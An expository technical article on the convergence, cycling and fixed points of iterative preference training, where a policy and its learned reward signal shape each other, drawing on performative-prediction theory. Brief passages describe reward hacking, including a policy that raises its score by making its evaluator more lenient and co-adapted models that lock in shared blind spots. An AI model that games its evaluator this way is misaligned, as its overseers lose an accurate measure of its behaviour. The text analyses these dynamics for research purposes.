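# When a policy and its learned preference signal shape each other: fixed points and convergence

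## A policy and a preference signal that depend on each other

Training from preferences is the usual way to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers as people would like. People or another model compare pairs of responses, and a learning algorithm turns the comparisons into a score. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the textbook version, developers do this once, with comparisons collected beforehand. Many newer pipelines repeat the process, and the model in training helps to produce the score. It may supply the responses for comparison or judge them, or its own success rate may set the standard it must meet next. Each update to the model then changes the score, which changes the target of the next update. The model and the score may eventually settle, possibly at a bad result, or they may cycle or move to an extreme.

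### From comparisons to a policy

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$. The *preference signal* is the set of scores or comparisons that determine which responses training makes more likely. The *evaluator* is the reward model, judge model or rule that produces this signal.

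The raw material is pairwise. Write $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ as an answer to $x$. The Bradley–Terry model compresses this whole table of probabilities into one number per response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it through latent strengths: every item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the usual form,

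$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. The response with reward log 9 beats the one with reward 0 in nine out of ten comparisons and the one with reward log 2 in nine out of eleven.

A *reward model* is a network that learns $r$ from data. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, by maximizing the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Because only the difference in reward matters, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt alone to $r$ changes neither the predicted preferences nor the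 best policy.

Training the policy then means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood before preference training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero only when they coincide. The *KL coefficient* $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. (Some papers use the same letter for its inverse.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

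$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the reference policy, multiply each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and normalise. Real training only approximates this, since nobody can sum over every possible text, but most of the theory starts from it.

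The formula also shows how strongly the policy responds to changes in the signal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) differentiates it and finds that the probability of $y$ increases with the reward of $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))/\beta$. For a response with probability one half, an extra 0.01 of reward adds about 2.5 percentage points when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.25 percentage points when $\beta$ is 1.

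### One round of the loop

So far the reward has stood still. To let it move, call *training state* whatever the evaluator learns from at a given moment: the policy's weights, its samples, its probabilities or its success rates. One round then has two steps. The evaluator step $E$ reads the training state and produces a signal, $r_t = E(\pi_t)$. The policy step $G$ trains against that signal, $\pi_{t+1} = G(r_t)$. Composing them gives the *update map* $T(\pi) = G(E(\pi))$, which takes the policy before a full round to the policy after it. With the KL-regularised solution as the policy step,

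$$T(\pi)(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_{\pi}(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and the subscript on $r_\pi$ carries the whole difficulty.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the policy and its reward model as a coupled dynamical system of this sort. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described.) To write the evaluator as a function of the policy, they assume that the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates and that its loss has a single minimum, which they guarantee by assuming strong convexity. Neural networks do not satisfy the second assumption in general. If either assumption fails, the evaluator's weights carry over from round to round, so one has to track the policy and evaluator together instead of the policy alone.

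A refitted reward can depend on the policy even if the annotators have not changed their minds. Small samples are one reason, but the dependence would remain with unlimited data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with infinitely many comparisons and a free choice of score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons, which voting theorists call the Borda score. If the policy supplies the comparisons, changing the policy changes what each response is compared against, and so can change its average win rate. Paraphrases also affect this average, because a policy that words one answer in twenty ways adds twenty separate responses to the comparisons.

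Munos and colleagues prove that if no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the sampling policy. If one does reproduce them, then in this ideal limit every policy that gives all responses some probability leads to the same reward up to a constant. The evaluator step then returns the same reward every time, and with a fixed reference policy the loop converges after one round.

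An example from the same paper shows what happens otherwise. Three annotators rank three responses as C > A > B, B > C > A and A > B > C. Each ranking is consistent, but across the group A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, A wins 54 per cent of its comparisons against that mixture, B wins 50 and C wins 46, so the fitted reward ranks A highest. If the probabilities change to 25, 25 and 50 per cent, the reward fitted to the same annotators' preferences ranks B highest.

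### Fixed points, stability, cycles and runaways

When the loop runs on this example with a reference policy that gives each response one third, the result depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy goes from 25, 50 and 25 per cent to about 39, 33 and 28, then to 34, 31 and 35, and approaches equal thirds. With $\beta = 0.1$, it jumps from the same starting point to 82, 15 and 3. C beats A, so the next round puts about 98 per cent on C. The following rounds put nearly everything on B, then on A, then on C again, and this cycle repeats forever.

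A *fixed point* is a policy that the update map leaves unchanged, $T(\pi^*) = \pi^*$. Equal thirds is a fixed point here for every $\beta$ because all win rates are one half, so the fitted rewards are equal and the policy step returns the reference. The loop *converges* from a given start if the policy approaches a fixed point over repeated rounds. A *cycle* is a run that returns to policies it has already visited, as with $\beta = 0.1$.

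A fixed point is *locally stable* if every start close enough to it stays close and returns to it. Linearising the two steps around equal thirds shows that each round multiplies the size of a small deviation by about $0.385/\beta$ and rotates it by 90 degrees. The point is therefore stable when $\beta$ is above about 0.385 and unstable when $\beta$ is below that, though it remains a fixed point in both cases. For policies on the boundary, such as one that gives a response probability zero, *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts only disturbances that lead to another valid policy. In its two-step task, the policy is a single number between 0 and 1. Both ends are stable, and between them is an unstable stationary point, to which the policy does not return after even a slight change in either direction. That point separates the two *basins*, the sets of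 starting policies that lead to one end or the other.

A *runaway* is a run that keeps moving in the same direction towards an extreme. This can happen even when the reward is fixed. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical iterative algorithms can apply the penalty against the previous round's policy instead of a fixed base model. With a constant reward $r$, the policy after $t$ rounds is then proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(t\,r/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A single round with coefficient $\beta/t$ would produce the same policy, so the penalty restrains the policy less as the rounds add up, and the probability of the top-scoring response approaches 1.

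### Three questions to keep apart

A fixed point usually exists, and the conditions for it are weak. With finitely many responses, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees one whenever the update map is continuous. The KL-regularised policy step is continuous as long as the reward varies continuously with the policy. A policy step that always picks the single response with the highest win rate is not continuous, and in the example of the three annotators it has no fixed point, since every response loses to some other response.

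A fixed point can exist without being unique. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a policy whose reward comes from agreement among its own answers. Almost every run ends at one of $n$ stable equilibria, and the starting point determines which one. Adding a strong enough smoothing term that pulls towards the uniform policy removes this multiplicity. With three or more answers and a smoothing strength above $n/(4(n-1))$, the only stationary policy is the uniform one, which hardly anyone would train a model to reach.

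The standard sufficient condition for training to reach a fixed point is that the update map be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two policies closer together by at least a constant factor. Weaker arguments may not show that the policy itself converges. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a contraction to show geometric convergence in self-rewarding training, but only for a condition number of the policy, which is a single summary figure. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the two models and discards any policy update that does worse on validation data, so that the new policy scores at least as well as the old one under the *old* reward model. This by itself cannot rule out a cycle. In the example of the three annotators, every round improves on the last under the reward in force at the time, yet the policy still cycles.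 The paper's sketched proof relies on alternating maximisation, which requires both steps to increase the same objective.

At a fixed point, training against an evaluator refitted to the policy's own behaviour leaves the policy unchanged. The policy and evaluator agree, but this doesn't show that the policy is good. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective $r^*$, which nobody observes, from the proxy used in training, which may come from human labels, an AI judge or an automatic checker. They argue that policies and evaluators which adapt to each other often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. This can happen because a policy that has stopped producing some kind of response also stops producing the comparisons that would show the evaluator to be wrong about it.

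Repeated retraining can converge and still miss the best available policy, even when the evaluator is not faulty. *Performative* reinforcement learning treats the reward and the environment as functions of the deployed policy. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is best under the conditions it creates, so that retraining returns the same policy. It is *performatively optimal* if it is best when each candidate is judged under the conditions that candidate would create. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier work in this field sought stable policies through repeated retraining, and that these policies are suboptimal.

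### How the signal comes to depend on the policy

Five kinds of dependence recur in the literature:

- Developers refit a reward model to comparisons between the policy's own samples.
- A filter picks the better responses from a batch that the policy has produced, and the policy trains on those.
- The signal measures how often a response beats the policy's current behaviour.
- The policy judges its own responses.
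- The standard for a reward rises or falls with the policy's measured ability.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes rewards that change because training revises the rule that computes them from rewards that change because a fixed rule receives a changing input. His main subject is bonus rewards added to a task, but the distinction is useful here too.

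Refitting a reward model changes the estimate of human preferences used to score outputs, but the preferences themselves are outside the loop and stay the same. Selecting among samples can also leave these preferences unchanged, since the people or scorer making the selection may apply the same criterion as the pool of samples changes.

When responses are judged against the policy's current behaviour, what counts as "better" can change as the policy changes, even though the rule for judging them stays fixed. Munos and colleagues define the preference for a response over a policy, $P(y \succ \pi)$, as its average win rate against that policy's responses. An ideal model of pairwise preferences does not depend on which policy sampled the pairs, so it can stay the same as the policy trains. Yet a response that wins 60 per cent of the time against today's policy may win 40 per cent against next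 month's, even if no annotator has changed their opinion.

The two are not fully distinct. When Bradley–Terry cannot capture the preferences, the refitted reward ranks responses by exactly this win rate against the current policy. The three annotators have no common ranking of A, B and C for a reward model to learn, so each refit redefines the reward for the current policy instead of improving an estimate of a fixed ranking.

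When a policy judges its own outputs, whether there is a correct verdict independent of the policy depends on the question. A sum has a right answer no matter who marks it, so the policy's verdict is an estimate that can be wrong, even if training never checks it. When the question is which of two poems is better and there is no outside judge, the policy's current taste is the only definition of "better" available in training. A standard tied to the policy's ability changes by design. The correct solution to a problem stays correct, but solving it may earn a reward early in training and nothing later, once the policy solves such problems every time.

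## When repeated retraining converges

A loop with one prompt and two responses is enough to show a policy settling, locking in or cycling. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the first response, and let the reference policy give each response one half. Suppose the evaluator scores the first response above the second by a gap of

$$g(p) = a + k(2p-1).$$

Here $a$ is the part of the gap that does not depend on the policy, and $k$ measures how the evaluator responds to the policy. With a positive $k$, the evaluator favours whichever response the policy already gives more often, as a judge would who mistook the familiar for the good. With a negative $k$, it favours the rarer response, as annotators might once they had seen the common one too many times. The KL-regularised policy step then gives

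$$p_{t+1} = \sigma\big(g(p_t)/\beta\big).$$

These examples use $\beta = 1$. With $a = 0.4$ and $k = 1$, a policy that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.67 and settles near 0.68, and every other starting value leads to the same limit. With $a = 0$ and $k = 3$, there are fixed points near 0.07, at 0.5 and near 0.93, and the one at 0.5 is unstable. A policy that starts at 0.51 reaches 0.85 after ten rounds and ends near 0.93, while one that starts at 0.49 ends near 0.07. With $a = 0$ and $k = -3$, the only fixed point is 0.5, and a policy that starts anywhere else ends up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.93.

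The condition that separates the first loop from the other two comes from a theory of predictive models that change the world they predict.

### Performative prediction

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. They describe the influence by a map $\mathcal{D}$ from models to data: deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The map itself stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution twice. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$, then *repeated risk minimisation* is the procedure

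$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

which refits the model completely, each time, to the data that the previous model induced. In a preference loop, $G$ is the update map $T$, the "data" are the rewards that the evaluator derives from the policy, and the loss is the KL-regularised objective with its sign reversed.

Stable and optimal models, which the previous section described in words, have short definitions in this notation:

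$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{S})}\, \ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The two differ only in whether a candidate faces the data of $\theta_S$ or its own.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the forecaster announces a chance of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ and is scored by squared error, and the true chance is $\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)X$. The stable forecast is $\theta_S = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta_O = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Take $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$. Retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, where the forecast matches the coin's true bias. The optimal forecast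 is 0.33, which overstates the resulting bias of 0.27. But the exaggeration makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, so the expected loss falls from 0.1875 at the stable forecast to 0.1833.

"Optimal" thus means optimal only for the loss used in training. In a preference loop, a performatively optimal policy would earn the highest score once its own effect on the evaluator is counted, and one way to do that is to make the evaluator more lenient. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most $b$ per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within $2bL/m$ of every optimal one, where $L$ and $m$ are constants from the convergence theorem.

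### Why the rounds get closer together

The theorem rests on three quantities. The *sensitivity* $L$ limits how far the data shift: deploying $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$ moves the distribution by at most $L\|\theta-\theta'\|$ in earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* $s$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The *strong convexity* $m$ is a minimum curvature: around its lowest point, the loss rises at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative $m$. Together they give

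$$\rho = \frac{L\,s}{m}.$$

If $\rho < 1$, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique stable model from every start.

The proof compares what happens after two different deployments, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Write $f$ for the average loss on the data that $\theta$ induces and $f'$ for the average loss on the data that $\theta'$ induces. Retraining returns the minimiser of each, $G(\theta)$ and $G(\theta')$. Since $f$ has curvature at least $m$ and its minimum is at $G(\theta)$, its slope at the other minimiser must be large enough to satisfy

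$$\big(G(\theta')-G(\theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla f\big(G(\theta')\big) \;\ge\; m\,\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|^2 .$$

The function $f'$ has its minimum at $G(\theta')$, so a small step from there towards $G(\theta)$ cannot lower it. This makes the same product, with $\nabla f'$ in place of $\nabla f$, at most zero. The two gradients differ only because the data differ. The data differ by at most $L\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and each unit of that difference changes the gradient by at most $s$. Subtracting one product from the other therefore gives

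$$m\,\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|^2 \;\le\; s\,L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|\,\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|,$$

and dividing by $m\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|$ leaves

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \rho\,\|\theta-\theta'\| .$$

So $G$ is a contraction when $\rho<1$, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. After $t$ rounds, the distance to that point is at most $\rho^t$ times the original distance. Optimisation researchers call this geometric shrinkage a linear rate. Cutting the distance a hundredfold takes at most 7 rounds when $\rho$ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

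*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the usual practice of stopping once the updates fall below a threshold. This is safe if $\rho$ is known, because the remaining distance is at most $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the last step. That bound equals the last step when $\rho = 0.5$ and 99 times the last step when $\rho = 0.99$. If $\rho$ is unknown, one cannot conclude from small updates alone that the policy is close to where it will converge. In the two-response loop with $k=3$, a policy at 0.501 moves by 0.0005 in the next round, so a threshold of 0.001 would stop the run near the unstable point, although further rounds would take the policy to 0.93.

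Perdomo and colleagues also show that the bound on $\rho$ cannot be relaxed. Let the loss be the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$, and suppose that deploying $\theta$ makes the outcome $1 + L\theta$. Here $s = m$, so $\rho = L$, and the retrained model is $1 + L\theta$. With $L = \tfrac12$, retraining converges to 2. With $L = 1$, each round adds 1 to the model, and no stable model exists because no $\theta$ satisfies $\theta = 1+\theta$. With $L = 2$, there is a stable model at $-1$, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing.

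Convergence depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $y\theta$, which is linear in $\theta$, for $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. The outcome $y$ is $L$ times the deployed $\theta$, with $L > 0$. If the deployed $\theta$ is positive, retraining gives $-1$, the next round gives 1, and the model keeps alternating between the two however small $L$ is. A policy step without a KL penalty has the same problem. Its objective is linear in the response probabilities, so a small change in scores can move the entire policy to a different response if it changes which one scores highest.

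They also tried the procedure on simulated loan applicants, who changed three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower the default risk that a logistic regression assigned them. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimum when applicants responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly.

With finite samples, the model reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable point. In the original analysis, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the finite-sample guarantee is useless for data as high-dimensional as text.

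### A stable point may exist and still be out of reach

A stable model exists under much weaker conditions. Perdomo and colleagues require a closed and bounded convex set of parameters, a continuous loss that is convex in the parameters, and data that respond with some finite sensitivity, however large. This result does not cover the example with no stable model, because its parameters can grow without limit. If $\theta$ is confined to the interval from $-10$ to 10, the run with $L=1$ climbs to 10 and stops there, so the stable model is just the edge of the permitted range. With $L=2$ on the same interval, there are three stable models, at $-10$, $-1$ and 10, and retraining reaches $-1$ only if it starts there.

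A unique fixed point does not guarantee convergence either. In the two-response loop with $k=-3$, the update map has slope $-1.5$ at its only fixed point, so each round moves a nearby policy to the opposite side of that point and about 1.5 times as far from it.

### The condition for a policy with a KL penalty

For language models, the constants $L$, $s$ and $m$ refer to network weights, and the loss is not convex in those weights. The argument is cleaner if we measure distance between policies directly and use the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem.

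Suppose the reward changes from $r$ to $r + \Delta$, and no response gains or loses more than $d$. Introduce the change gradually, as $r + \tau\Delta$ with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1, and let $\pi_\tau$ be the exact policy along the way. Differentiating the formula for it gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\tau(y)}{d\tau} = \frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\beta}\,\big(\Delta(y) - \bar\Delta_\tau\big), \qquad \bar\Delta_\tau = \sum_{y'} \pi_\tau(y')\,\Delta(y').$$

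A response gains probability only if its reward rises by more than the current average. The *total variation* distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, or equivalently the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any set of responses. The policy therefore moves, in total variation, at a speed of at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \sum_y \pi_\tau(y)\,\big|\Delta(y) - \bar\Delta_\tau\big| .$$

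The sum is a mean absolute deviation. It cannot exceed the standard deviation, and for a quantity confined between $-d$ and $d$ the standard deviation cannot exceed $d$. Adding up the movement over the whole change gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{r+\Delta}, \pi_r) \le \frac{d}{2\beta}.$$

Now let $\kappa$ be the strength of the evaluator's response: if two policies differ by $\delta$ in total variation, the rewards learned from them differ by at most $\kappa\delta$ on every response. One full round turns a difference of $\delta$ into at most $\kappa\delta/(2\beta)$. The loop is a contraction, with one fixed point that every start reaches, whenever

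$$\kappa < 2\beta .$$

With many prompts the same argument works if one takes the largest distance over prompts.

This restates the condition $\rho < 1$. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the contraction proof carries over from Euclidean distance to any other norm. If we measure the distance between policies by the sum of absolute differences, the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ has strong convexity $\beta$, which supplies the curvature that the linear loss lacked. The reward enters the objective linearly, so the relevant smoothness is 1 and $\rho = \kappa/(2\beta)$.

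In the two-response loop, $\kappa$ is the absolute value of $k$. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so we can assign half of it to each response, with opposite signs. Moving $p$ by $\delta$ then changes each reward by $|k|\delta$.

| $a$ | $k$ | $\beta$ | $\rho = \lvert k\rvert/(2\beta)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | settles near 0.68 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | ends near 0.07 or 0.93, depending on the start |
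| 0 | −3 | 1 | 1.5 | alternates between 0.07 and 0.93 |
| 0 | 3 or −3 | 2 | 0.75 | settles at 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | settles above 0.99 |

The last row shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $a=2$, the first response is so much better that the policy almost always gives it, and even a large change in reward then hardly moves the probabilities. The bound must also cover policies with probabilities near one half, where a change in reward moves them most. It also ignores the sign of $k$, so a value above 1 does not distinguish a loop that locks in from one that cycles.

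With a large enough $\beta$, the loop converges for any finite $\kappa$, but only because the policy is held near its reference. In the first row of the table, raising $\beta$ to 10 moves the fixed point from 0.68 to 0.51, so the loop converges but the policy has learned almost nothing. Anagnostides and colleagues warn in general terms that stronger regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. This happens in the loop with $k=3$, where at $\beta = 2$ the stable policies at 0.07 and 0.93 have disappeared and only the reference policy remains.

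The harder practical problem is establishing a bound $\kappa$ that holds for every pair of policies and every response, including responses that neither policy would plausibly produce, for which a refitted reward model has the least data. An evaluator with a threshold has no finite $\kappa$. For example, if it gives a full point to whichever of two responses the policy produces more often, an arbitrarily small change in probability across 0.5 reverses the reward. Approximate training is easier to handle. If each round's policy is within $e$ of the exact solution in total variation, a contracting loop still ends within $e/(1-\rho)$ of the fixed point.

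So far, the theory is mostly a guide to what to look for in real language models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) restates the requirement that sensitivity be small relative to the curvature of the loss, and describes its results on retraining language models as an echo of these stability results. This is a weaker claim than applying the theorem, which would require knowing the sensitivity and curvature constants.

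### Finding a stable point when ρ exceeds 1

If simple retraining fails above $\rho = 1$, there is probably no other algorithm that can find the stable point efficiently in general. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete* when $\rho$ is only slightly larger than 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but finding it may be hard. The standard picture is an enormous network of paths in which every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find any other end, and at least one must exist. Following the arrows works, but the path may have exponentially many points. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating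 alone. Researchers know no efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem and doubt that one exists.

The reduction is short. Take the loss $\tfrac12\|x\|^2 - x^{\top}z$, and let deploying $x$ produce the single data point $z = g(x)$. Both $s$ and $m$ equal 1, and retraining returns exactly $g(x)$. Now take any hard fixed-point problem, with a map $\Phi$ from the parameter set to itself, and define

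$$g(x) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,\Phi(x)$$

for a small $\lambda$. This map moves $x$ only a small part of the way towards $\Phi(x)$. It has the same fixed points as $\Phi$, but because it barely changes anything, its sensitivity is barely above 1. A model that is stable for $g$ therefore solves the original problem. The price is accuracy, since the distance between $x$ and $g(x)$ is only $\lambda$ times the distance between $x$ and $\Phi(x)$, and one has to find the stable model of $g$ that much more precisely.

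This is why the excess over 1 in the theorem depends on the desired precision $\epsilon$. The problem is hard for some $\rho \le 1 + O(\epsilon)$. A rough answer is provably hard to find only when $\rho$ exceeds 1 by some constant, and as the excess shrinks toward zero, hardness is proven only for correspondingly finer precision. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift as an affine function of the model (a linear function plus a constant).

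The problem remains tractable when $\rho$ is only slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches precision $\epsilon$ when $\rho$ is at most about $1 + \epsilon^4$, in time polynomial in the number of parameters and in $\log(1/\epsilon)$. They also prove a lower bound without relying on any conjecture about PPAD. An algorithm that can learn about the loop only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns needs a number of deployments exponential in the number of parameters, even for a fixed precision.

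These are worst-case results, and finding a stable policy for a particular preference loop may be far easier. In the two-response example, you can find all the fixed points by plotting the update map. The hardness result rules out an efficient method that would find a stable policy for every evaluator whose response is somewhat too strong.

### Mixtures of models

The hardness results concern a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the learner randomise over several models and find that most of the difficulty disappears. A mixture is stable if no single alternative would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced:

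$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta') .$$

Farina and Perdomo take their worked example from the original paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The model $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, the outcome $z$ is 1 if $\theta$ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is $(z-\theta)^2$. No model is stable, because retraining on an outcome of 1 gives a model of 1, which changes the outcome to 0, and retraining on that gives a model of 0, which changes the outcome back to 1. Discontinuities like this are common wherever someone acts on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite schools in Wisconsin that assign help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

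Alternating between 0 and 1 is not a stable mixture, because its average loss is 1, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes. If the learner instead refits each time to the entire history of outcomes, starting from 1, the next models are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. These models converge to 1/2, about half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better. In this example the limit is also performatively optimal, which does not hold in general.

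The theorem behind this uses *regret*, the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data sequence. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds $R$, goes to zero as $R$ grows, even when an adversary chooses the data after seeing each model. The guarantee therefore covers performative data, which depend on the deployed model. Each sample is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model induces, so the differences between sampled and expected losses average out to zero. The uniform mixture over all the deployed models is therefore stable up to the regret divided by $R$, in expectation over the samples.

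The result needs no bound on $L$ and no continuity of $\mathcal{D}$. For retraining on the full history with a strongly convex loss, the shortfall from stability is at most $\frac{B^2}{2m}\cdot\frac{1+\log R}{R}$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradient. In the threshold example, this limit is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent still achieves a rate of $1/\sqrt{R}$.

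However, a stable mixture is a weaker result than a stable policy. The individual models may keep changing forever, and the developer would have to keep the old ones and choose among them at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that, under the earlier result, the number of models that must be deployed to reach precision $\epsilon$ is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. In preference training, each deployment could require another round of annotation. The regret bounds for familiar algorithms also assume convex losses, which is again a problem for network weights.

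### When the policy also changes what happens next

So far, each response has ended the episode. In reinforcement learning, an action can affect the situations that follow, as when an agent's message changes what a user asks next. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) let the deployed policy $\pi$ determine both a reward function $r_\pi$ and a transition function $P_\pi$, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

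Stable policies can be suboptimal here even with a single state. In an example by Mandal and colleagues, a policy plays action A with probability $p$, and the rewards are $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon p$ for A and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon p$ for B. This is the two-response loop with $a = k = -\varepsilon$ and no KL penalty. Always playing B is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Playing A a quarter of the time earns $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because occasionally playing A raises the reward for B. Retraining immediately moves away from that policy, because B has a higher reward than A whenever $p$ is positive.

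To prove convergence, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there. They subtract a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared length of this measure. Changing the policy now changes which occupancy measures are possible at all, so the earlier proof does not apply directly, and they obtain a contraction by working with the dual form of the optimisation problem. If the reward and transition functions have sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ and there are $S$ states, repeated optimisation converges when

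$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4} .$$

The constants are so large that with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about two million, and the penalty would overwhelm rewards of ordinary size. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the unpenalised problem has a stable point for any finite sensitivities, but it does not provide a way to reach one.

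The experiments show the same dependence at much smaller values of $\lambda$. One agent steered an actor through a grid while other agents, which could override its moves, adapted to its policy. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded too sharply to small differences in value. When they responded more gently, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the learner has only samples, the deployed policy must also sometimes visit the states and take the actions that the new optimum would use, or the data contain no information about them.

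Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether mixtures remove the need for such assumptions here too. The answer depends on which deviations one considers. A mixture is *globally* stable if no other policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture induced. It is *locally* stable if no alternative looks better when its advantage in each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state. A single policy is locally stable exactly when no small change to it improves the reward to first order.

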